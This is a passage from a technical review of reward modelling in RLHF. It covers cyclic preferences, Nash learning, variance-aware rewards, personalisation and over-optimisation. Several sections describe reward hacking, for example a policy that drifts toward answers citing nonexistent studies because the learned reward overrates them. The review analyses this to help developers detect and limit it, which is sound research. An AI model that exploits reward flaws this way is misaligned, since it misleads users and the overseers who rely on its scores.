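The robot then changes its weights by

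−α × w × (change in features),

where α is the step size and w is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. Ordinary learning sets w to 1. To calibrate w, the team recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain.

Another 12 people took part in the user study, which both papers report. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When it lacked the feature, the final path was significantly closer to the desired one, measured on the robot's features, if β was estimated rather than fixed (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated, but their answers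 about whether the robot completed the task as they wanted did not differ significantly.

This last result fits what the method does. A robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the table, but it still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

### A careless person or a missing feature?

A low β can mean that the person acted carelessly or that the robot lacks a feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose actions.

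The same ambiguity arises with comparisons, where β multiplies the gap between two scores. For the three raters whose pooled preferences form a cycle, the best fit predicts one half on every pair, so the best β is zero. Three people tossing coins would also give β = 0, even though they have no preferences and each of the raters is perfectly consistent.

Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was correctly low for every θ. But from a different starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people were trying to avoid it.

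Distance from the table caused the opposite problem. The robot had this feature, and the ideal path under the feature's formula dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. But most people lowered the cup gradually, so one demonstration was often too little to identify the goal, though all 12 combined were enough.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive set of hypotheses makes misfit harder to detect, because some hypothesis can explain almost any single input. Reward models for language are an extreme case, because they can fit nearly every training label. A β estimated from those labels would be high even if the model were badly misspecified. Held-out or repeated comparisons would give a better estimate, but a low β could still result from either a narrow model or careless raters.

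### Models that can express a cycle

If tests show that one score per response is too restrictive, the developer can model pairs of responses. The most flexible version takes both responses as input and predicts which one raters will prefer, but comparing every pair among 64 responses then takes 2,016 runs of the model.

The general preference model needs only one reading per response. It gives each response a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates the log-odds for a pair from the two vectors. In the simplest case the vectors are points on a circle, and

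log-odds that A beats B = λ × sin(angle of B − angle of A).

If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240° and λ = 0.8, the log-odds are 0.8 × sin 120° = 0.69, or about log 2, for A over B, B over C and C over A. This reproduces the three raters' pooled preferences almost exactly.

However, no fourth response D on this circle can beat the other three. The sines of the angles from D to three evenly spaced points always add up to zero, so D can't have positive log-odds against all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that more dimensions allow such a response in some cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles that don't allow one.

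They therefore add an ordinary score:

log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part.

This is the same kind of split as HodgeRank's, except that a network learns both parts and can apply them to new responses. In the example, D wins every comparison if its score is 2 and the others' scores are 0, because the cyclic part never exceeds 0.8.

Huang and colleagues first tested this on artificial preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat all three. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the fourth response, then to 100% as they learned the cycle. The split model reached 75% faster than the general preference model, whose smallest version never learned the cycle.

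They then trained models on a public preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model usually picks the best of four responses. The table gives average scores across six subject areas. For each cycle-capable model, it gives the score for the better of the two sizes tested.

| Preference model | Based on Gemma-2B | Based on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
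| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Score plus cyclic part | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains are small and may have little to do with cycles. Removing a constraint on the vectors in the larger Llama version raised its score from 70.67% to 71.25%, so minor design choices matter about as much as the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues stress the results on questions with several equally good answers, where the split model based on Llama scored 74.51% and the Bradley-Terry model scored 73.53%. Those percentages fit a set of 102 questions, which would make the difference one question.

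The trained model also doesn't cleanly separate the cyclic part from the ordinary ranking. The vectors should average to zero, so that the cyclic part favours no response overall. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking. The size of the cyclic part is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

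### Choosing a response when none is best

A model that represents a cycle leaves open which response to give. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each response, that no other policy beats more than half the time. In symbols, the target is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where the language model uses policy π and an imaginary opponent uses π′. For the three raters, a policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three. Giving each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, so that is the solution.

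The solution can look odd when the cycle is uneven. Suppose answer A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The Nash policy gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, although A has the highest average win rate. The policy rarely gives B because A beats it so often, and when B is rare, C seldom faces the only answer that usually beats it. People who ask the same question would also get different answers by chance.

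If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response. In the earlier example of 100 raters, it would choose A, which narrowly beats both rivals, while the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. But the Nash policy doesn't account for how much people care. In the example of the chatbot for college applicants, it would never mention the grant, because 55% of users slightly prefer the answer without it.

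*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes a sequential variant in which the opponent sees the first response before choosing its own. With no other terms in the objective, the first player should choose the response with the lowest maximum loss rate against any other response. In the uneven cycle, that is A or C, which each lose at most 60% of the time.

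A developer can approach the Nash policy through self-play. In each round, the developer estimates how often each response beats the current policy's responses and makes the more successful ones more likely. When preferences form a cycle, the current policy keeps circling, because more A makes C successful, more C makes B successful, and more B makes A successful. Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee for the average of the policies over many rounds.

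Their own version of self-play starts with the ordinary score and gradually adds the cyclic part. With the setting used in the experiments, the score has weight 1 + 1/√t in round t, and the cyclic part has weight 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, and by the third its weight is 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the score.

With Gemma-2B as the preference model, this method won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark after three rounds, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Ordinary self-play with a Bradley-Terry model won 40.9%. But the preferences that guided this training were less cyclic than those the preference model had learned, so the higher win rate is only weak evidence that representing cycles produces better answers.

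### The cost of dropping the scores

A learner that estimates a separate probability for every pair of responses, instead of a score for each response, has more to estimate. With n responses to a prompt, the scores have n − 1 free values and the pair probabilities have n(n − 1)/2, which is n/2 times as many. For a fixed number of comparisons, the excess loss from estimation error is roughly proportional to the number of free values. The typical error in a probability is proportional to the square root of this loss, so it grows by a factor of about √(n/2), which is five for 50 responses.

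Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strong the cycles are. With ten responses, separate probabilities add 36 free values, and estimating them from N comparisons adds about 18/N to the excess loss. If cycles add 0.0566 to the loss of the best scores, as they do for the three raters, separate probabilities predict better after about 320 comparisons. If cycles add only 0.001, it takes about 18,000 comparisons. Models that use short vectors need less data, but they can express only some patterns of preference.

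Standard reward learning may also satisfy majority criteria more often than its critics suggest. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2025) argues that it does so when every pair of responses has exactly one label. If the reward model can also give each response any score, a response that wins all its comparisons ranks first, because raising its score always lowers the loss. For the same reason, if the labels are consistent with a ranking, the fitted scores follow that ranking.

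This result concerns the majority among the labels, which is just one rater's choice when each pair has a single label. In the example of 100 raters, if a randomly drawn rater labels each pair, the population's choice, A, wins both its comparisons only 26% of the time, while B wins both of its own 49% of the time. When B wins both, the learner ranks B first and still satisfies the criterion.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

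A wider model can also represent disagreement about each response. A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together, so it treats two mediocre answers much like two answers that divide opinion. In Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, each response has an average reward r and a spread s. People's rewards follow a normal distribution, and

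P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Comparisons alone do not determine both the gap in quality between two responses and their spreads. A gap of 1 with spreads of 1 gives A a 76% chance of winning, and so does a gap of 2 with spreads of 2. To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues also ask whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

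Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, the response has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. The team proves that two thresholds are enough to determine the average and spread for every response.

In their experiments, an existing reward model or an AI judge, rather than people, scored each response, and the team turned the score into two extra yes-or-no labels. These labels do not vary from person to person, so they can't directly measure how much people disagree. Only the comparisons, which several annotators had judged, contain that information.

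The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for models trained on HelpSteer3 data, starting from a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Average and spread, comparisons only | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| With labels from the Skywork reward model | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.9% | 61.4% |
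| With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread did not help until the team added the extra labels. The Bradley-Terry model did not receive those labels, so the improvement may come from the judges' knowledge of quality rather than the spread. Results also varied by dataset. On MultiPref, another set of comparisons with several annotators, using labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model, but 58.2% on PPE-P, compared with 59.3%.

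Fang and colleagues used the spread to help pick the best of several responses. They subtracted a multiple of it from the reward model's average, which penalises responses whose reward is uncertain. This led to better choices, as scored by a larger reward model.

A model of this kind still can't express a cycle in majority preferences, because the response with the higher average is always more likely to win. It also can't represent the HodgeRank example, where A beats C less often than A beats B or B beats C. Whatever the spreads, the rate at which A beats C must be at least as high as the lower of the other two rates.

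It can also repeat the Bradley-Terry model's mistake about the college grant because, with only comparisons, it must give the higher average to the answer that more users choose. Asking real users whether each answer is above a given threshold would help. With thresholds of 3 and 6, all users put the answer with the grant above 3, and 45% put it above 6. For the answer without the grant, 55% put it above 3 and none put it above 6.

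### Conditioning on the rater

If the cycle or disagreement comes from pooling different people's ratings, the model can take the person as an input. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) surveys ways to do this. The model can learn a vector for each user, adjust a small set of parameters for each user, or split the reward into a shared part and a personal part. Developers can also put the user's past conversations or stated preferences in the prompt, which requires no further training.

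Gârbacea cites earlier work in which personalised language models beat ordinary ones by 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. This suggests that information about the user is useful, but it doesn't measure how much of a reward model's residual error comes from leaving that information out.

New users are the main difficulty, because the model has no ratings from them. If people fall into a few known types, a few questions may be enough to identify a new user's type. For the three raters, two comparisons are enough, A against B and then B against C. Someone who chooses A and then B is the first rater's type, someone who chooses B both times is the second's, and someone who chooses A and then C is the third's.

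People sometimes choose the answer they don't prefer, so adapting to a user too quickly can make predictions worse. Suppose 90% of users prefer short answers, 10% prefer long ones, and everyone picks the wrong one 20% of the time. A new user who picks a long answer once still has a 69% chance of preferring short ones. Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, but that requires the model to weigh each person's few ratings against everyone else's.

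Personalisation also has risks that the residual does not measure. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and locking in a user's current values. She proposes universal safety rules that no user's preferences can override. Someone has to choose those rules for everybody, so the problem of combining conflicting preferences remains wherever one answer must serve many people.

### Changing how people give ratings

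The developer can leave the model alone and collect different ratings. To find the comparisons that most need a human label, Formenti and colleagues train several preference models and look for pairs of responses on which the models' predictions differ most. One language model writes responses that keep this disagreement low, and another is given each response and writes an alternative that raises the disagreement. In small experiments with artificial preferences, this process found more pairs on which the preference models' average prediction was wrong.

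Disagreement between models is better at revealing missing data than at revealing a model class that is too narrow. Every Bradley-Terry model trained on enough labels from the three raters would predict a probability of one half on all three pairs, so the models would agree even though all of them were wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to make people's choices fit the model. In their multi-step tasks, people compare short stretches of behaviour. Most learners assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. Under the alternative regret model, people prefer the stretch that loses less compared with the best possible decisions.

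In one task, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose the goal is five moves away and raters choose between two stretches of driving. The first moves two steps away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −1. The second moves two steps towards the goal, for a total of −2. Under the total-reward model, 73% of choices favour the first stretch. Under the regret model, 95% favour the second, because the first lowers the best achievable final score from 45 to 42 and the second doesn't lower it. A learner that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret these choices even if everyone agrees about the rewards.

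The team tested three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a chosen rule. Showing people the total reward or the regret of each stretch brought their choices close to that rule, but this requires knowing the rewards that the learner is supposed to discover. Training people to follow a rule also worked well, but in a follow-up where they had to apply their training to a new task, training on one of the rules had no effect, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some rules and settings but not others.

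These methods may matter less for current language models. The rules differ mainly when people judge a sequence of decisions, and most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be more useful for longer interactions.

The main objection is that influencing people's answers may change what the answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not the rewards behind them. They could check this because the rewards in their tasks were known, but a developer asking which of two essays is better has no known reward to check against. The paper also cites evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system. It cites other research that treats preference ratings as survey measurements, which depend on how the question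 is asked.

The rater in the earlier summaries example had cyclic preferences. If the developer trained that rater to consider only accuracy, the cycle would disappear and a model with one score per summary could fit every choice. The residual would fall, but the model would no longer reflect how much the rater values a quick read. To find out whether the training had improved the ratings, the developer would need separate evidence, such as which summary the rater chooses when they have to use one.

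## Does a small residual mean the reward is safe to optimise?

A small residual does not make a reward safe to optimise. The residual is an average over the responses that people compared, but optimisation moves the language model towards the responses with the highest scores, which may be rare in the data. If the reward model badly overrates a few rare responses, the residual hardly changes, but a language model that maximises this reward may produce mostly those responses.

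### An error in 1% of responses

Suppose some of a language model's answers to medical questions cite studies that do not exist. Raters check the citations and mark these answers down, but the training data contain few such answers, and the reward model scores them highly.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Mediocre | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
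| Flawed | 1% | −1 | 2.5 |

If each comparison pairs two random answers and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true rewards have an expected loss of 0.526 and the learned rewards 0.547. The excess of 0.021 is just over a third of the excess in the three-rater example. Accuracy falls from 69.3% to 68.0%, a drop smaller than the standard error of a test on 1,000 comparisons.

The simplest way to optimise a reward is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score.

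| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing a flawed one | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.76 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.58 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.77 |

With four samples, the reward model mostly picks good answers over mediocre ones, but with 64 the result is worse than with no optimisation. The learned reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that number would think the answers were steadily improving.

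### When does a low average error limit the damage?

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that for a given data distribution, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, where regret is the policy's shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have an average error that low and still lead to a policy with high regret.

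A short calculation shows why both results hold. Suppose the average absolute error is ε and every response has a probability of at least m in the data. The error on a single response can't exceed ε/m, or that response alone would push the average above ε. The regret from choosing the response with the highest learned reward is therefore at most 2ε/m. If the rarest response has a probability of 1%, an average error of 0.0025 keeps the regret to at most 0.5. If its probability is one in a million, the average error has to be 10,000 times smaller to give the same bound. Most long responses are far rarer than that, so no realistic test error gives a useful guarantee.

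RLHF usually adds a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π₀. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(learned reward of y / β).

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with this kind of regularisation. For example, with β = 1, a response might have a one-in-a-million probability before optimisation, a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 20. Its error adds only 0.00002 to the average error, but if all other learned rewards lie between 0 and 2, the response gets over 98% of the probability after optimisation.

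Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a less extreme example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Original probability | Chance that it is acceptable | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the original outputs, the learned reward correlates with acceptability at 0.88. As β approaches zero, however, the policy produces only the third output, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4. Gans concentrates on this limit, but milder optimisation, with β at about 0.035, raises average acceptability to 0.86. It drops below its starting value only when β is less than about 0.008. Whether this reward is safe therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises it.

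*Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides a guarantee for mild optimisation. It measures the distance from the reference policy by the χ² divergence, which for single responses is the sum of (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y). If the learned and true rewards have a correlation of ρ > 0 under the reference policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ,

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. To see why, split the learned reward into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. A policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, and the formula subtracts this worst case.

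In Gans's example with β = 0.1, the formula guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.056, and it actually rises by 0.081. For a policy that always gives the third output, χ² is 49 and the formula guarantees nothing. That policy's KL divergence is only 3.9, so a χ² penalty is much better at discouraging a policy from concentrating on rare outputs. In the *Correlated Proxies* experiments, which use environments with rewards known to be exploitable, χ² regularisation often achieved a higher true reward than KL regularisation.

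Using the guarantee requires an estimate of ρ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a penalty proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so the weaker the correlation, the closer the penalty keeps the policy to the reference. But developers don't observe the true reward, and an estimate of ρ based on human ratings is affected by the raters' mistakes.

### Errors in the model of the person

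A learner can also go wrong by misjudging how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a small error of this kind can distort the learned reward. In their setting, the learner records a person's actions and finds the reward parameters θ that make those actions most likely under an assumed model of the person. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence from the person's true action probabilities to the assumed ones.

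In the worst case, a tiny divergence between how a person behaves and how the learner assumes they behave can cause a large error in the inferred θ. For any dataset of continuous actions, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, in every situation and for every θ. The squared error in the inferred θ is still more than half of the largest possible value.

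In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and a higher θ makes higher actions more rewarding. The learner observes the action 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person has a bias that appears only when θ is that low and makes them greatly overvalue a narrow range of actions around 1. Narrowing this range can make the divergence arbitrarily small. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the dataset.

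They also prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

This bound requires a single best-fitting value of θ. It also requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in θ, with a curvature of at least c, under both the true and the assumed model. Once an action starts becoming less likely as θ rises, it therefore can't become more likely again. If c = 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 limits the expected squared error to 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2. Halving the typical error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

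The concavity condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The condition also generally fails for neural reward models, whose loss is not convex in their parameters.

Their experiments support the reassuring result. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad, the simulated people misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

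The team then recorded ten real players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the learner's assumed model moved closer to this policy, the error in the reward fell steadily.

However, each of these rewards had only one unknown parameter, such as the position of the pad. A reward model for language has very many parameters and can be wrong about 1% of responses and right about the rest. The bound also limits the error in θ, not the regret of the optimised policy. Hong and colleagues chose to measure error in θ because some environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards.

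A model that is far from the truth can do a lot of damage even when the human bias it misses isn't contrived. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know what kind of irrational behaviour to expect with learners that assume people are noisily rational. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't notice a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they considered both will conclude that the larger reward is not worth much more to them.

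### Does any deviation from Bradley-Terry multiply the data needed?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that even a tiny deviation from the Bradley-Terry model causes a sudden jump in the data needed to rank n options. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two scores and γ the largest gap between a true preference probability and the best Bradley-Terry prediction. According to the thesis, the number of comparisons needed grows as n log n / Δ² when γ = 0, but as n²/γ², up to a logarithmic factor, for any γ above zero. The result assumes random pairs and an adversary who chooses the deviations to hide the ranking. Guo notes that choosing the pairs more cleverly could avoid the increase.

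The proof does not establish the jump. The full version shows that the learner needs at least log n / (4γ²) comparisons, then treats this as equivalent to n²/γ². For 500 options and γ = 0.1, the first expression is about 155 and the second is 25 million. The shorter version in the main text fails for a different reason. Its inequalities give a lower bound proportional to n²γ²/Δ², which goes to zero as γ does and so can't produce a jump.

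The formula n²/γ² also wrongly decreases as γ grows. The full proof allows deviations of up to γ, so it allows all the preferences at γ = 0.1 that it allows at γ = 0.01. The worst case therefore can't be easier at 0.1, but the formula requires 100 times less data there. The thesis is also inconsistent about where the jump occurs, which is at any γ above zero in the theorem but at Δ/n in the full proof.

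In Guo's simulations, a deviation of 0.01 raised the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 options, and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500. But Guo acknowledges that measurements at nonzero values of γ can't confirm a jump at zero.

Older results are also evidence against a general jump in the amount of data needed. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that ranking options by their number of wins is optimal without any assumptions about the preference probabilities. Heckel (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, finds that assuming a model such as Bradley-Terry reduces the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor. That result applies when the learner can choose which pair to compare next and the probabilities stay away from zero. Both methods rank options by how often they win, and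 this order may differ from that of the underlying scores Guo wants to recover. But a developer who only needs a ranking by average win rate has no reason to plan for a quadratic increase in data.

### Large residuals that do no harm

A large residual can be harmless if it comes from disagreement over options that are about equally good. Suppose 90% of comparisons are between two good answers that differ only in wording, and raters split evenly. In the other 10%, 99% of raters prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one. A perfect reward model would have a loss of 0.63 and an accuracy of only 55%, but optimising it would still avoid the dangerous answers.

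*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests optimisation with very noisy labels. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and noise flips 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. A model that ranked every pair correctly would therefore fail to match about a third of them. The results followed the same scaling trend as without noise, though slightly less closely, which may mean that noisy labels require more comparisons. The experiment does not cover preference cycles or lasting differences between raters.

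Even excess loss can be harmless. The three-rater cycle has a higher excess loss than the medical example. But if a first choice is worth the same to every rater, and so are a second choice and a third choice, all three options have the same average value, and a policy could choose any of them without losing any.

But an even split does not prove that the options are equally good. In the college chatbot example, the minority who needed the grant cared far more about the answer.

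### Checks that look beyond the average

Breaking the residual down by type of prompt or response can reveal errors that don't show up in the average. In the medical example, about 20 of every 1,000 held-out comparisons include a flawed answer. The reward model would predict about three of these correctly, while the true rewards would predict about 17. But the developer has to think of the right category first, and needs repeated ratings to tell whether a category's high loss is only noise.

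Fresh ratings of the optimised policy's outputs can reveal an error in the reward model without the developer having to guess where it is. Suppose the medical model generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and raters compare it with an ordinary answer. The reward model predicts that raters will prefer the selected answer 73% of the time, but they prefer it only 44% of the time. Optimisation has made the flawed answers common enough that 100 comparisons, with a standard error of about five points, would make the problem obvious.

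Developers can also train several reward models separately and compare their scores for the highest-scoring responses. Models trained from different random starts or on different samples may give rare responses very different scores, and a policy that avoids responses whose scores differ widely is less likely to exploit one model's mistake. But if all the models have learned the same shortcut, such as giving longer answers higher scores, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

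Another check is to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* points out that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy they trained alongside it. During that training, the reward model keeps receiving data on the policy's current behaviour. A new policy may, while learning, behave in ways that these data no longer cover well. In experiments on simple grid tasks and simulated control, some learned rewards failed to train new policies, and the severity of the failure depended on the reward model's design and the mix of data.

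Passing these checks at one level of optimisation does not guarantee safety at the next. In the medical example, the best of four answers would get excellent ratings, but the best of 64 is worse than an ordinary answer. Fresh ratings are also only as reliable as the raters, who might prefer the flawed answers too if they stopped checking the citations.
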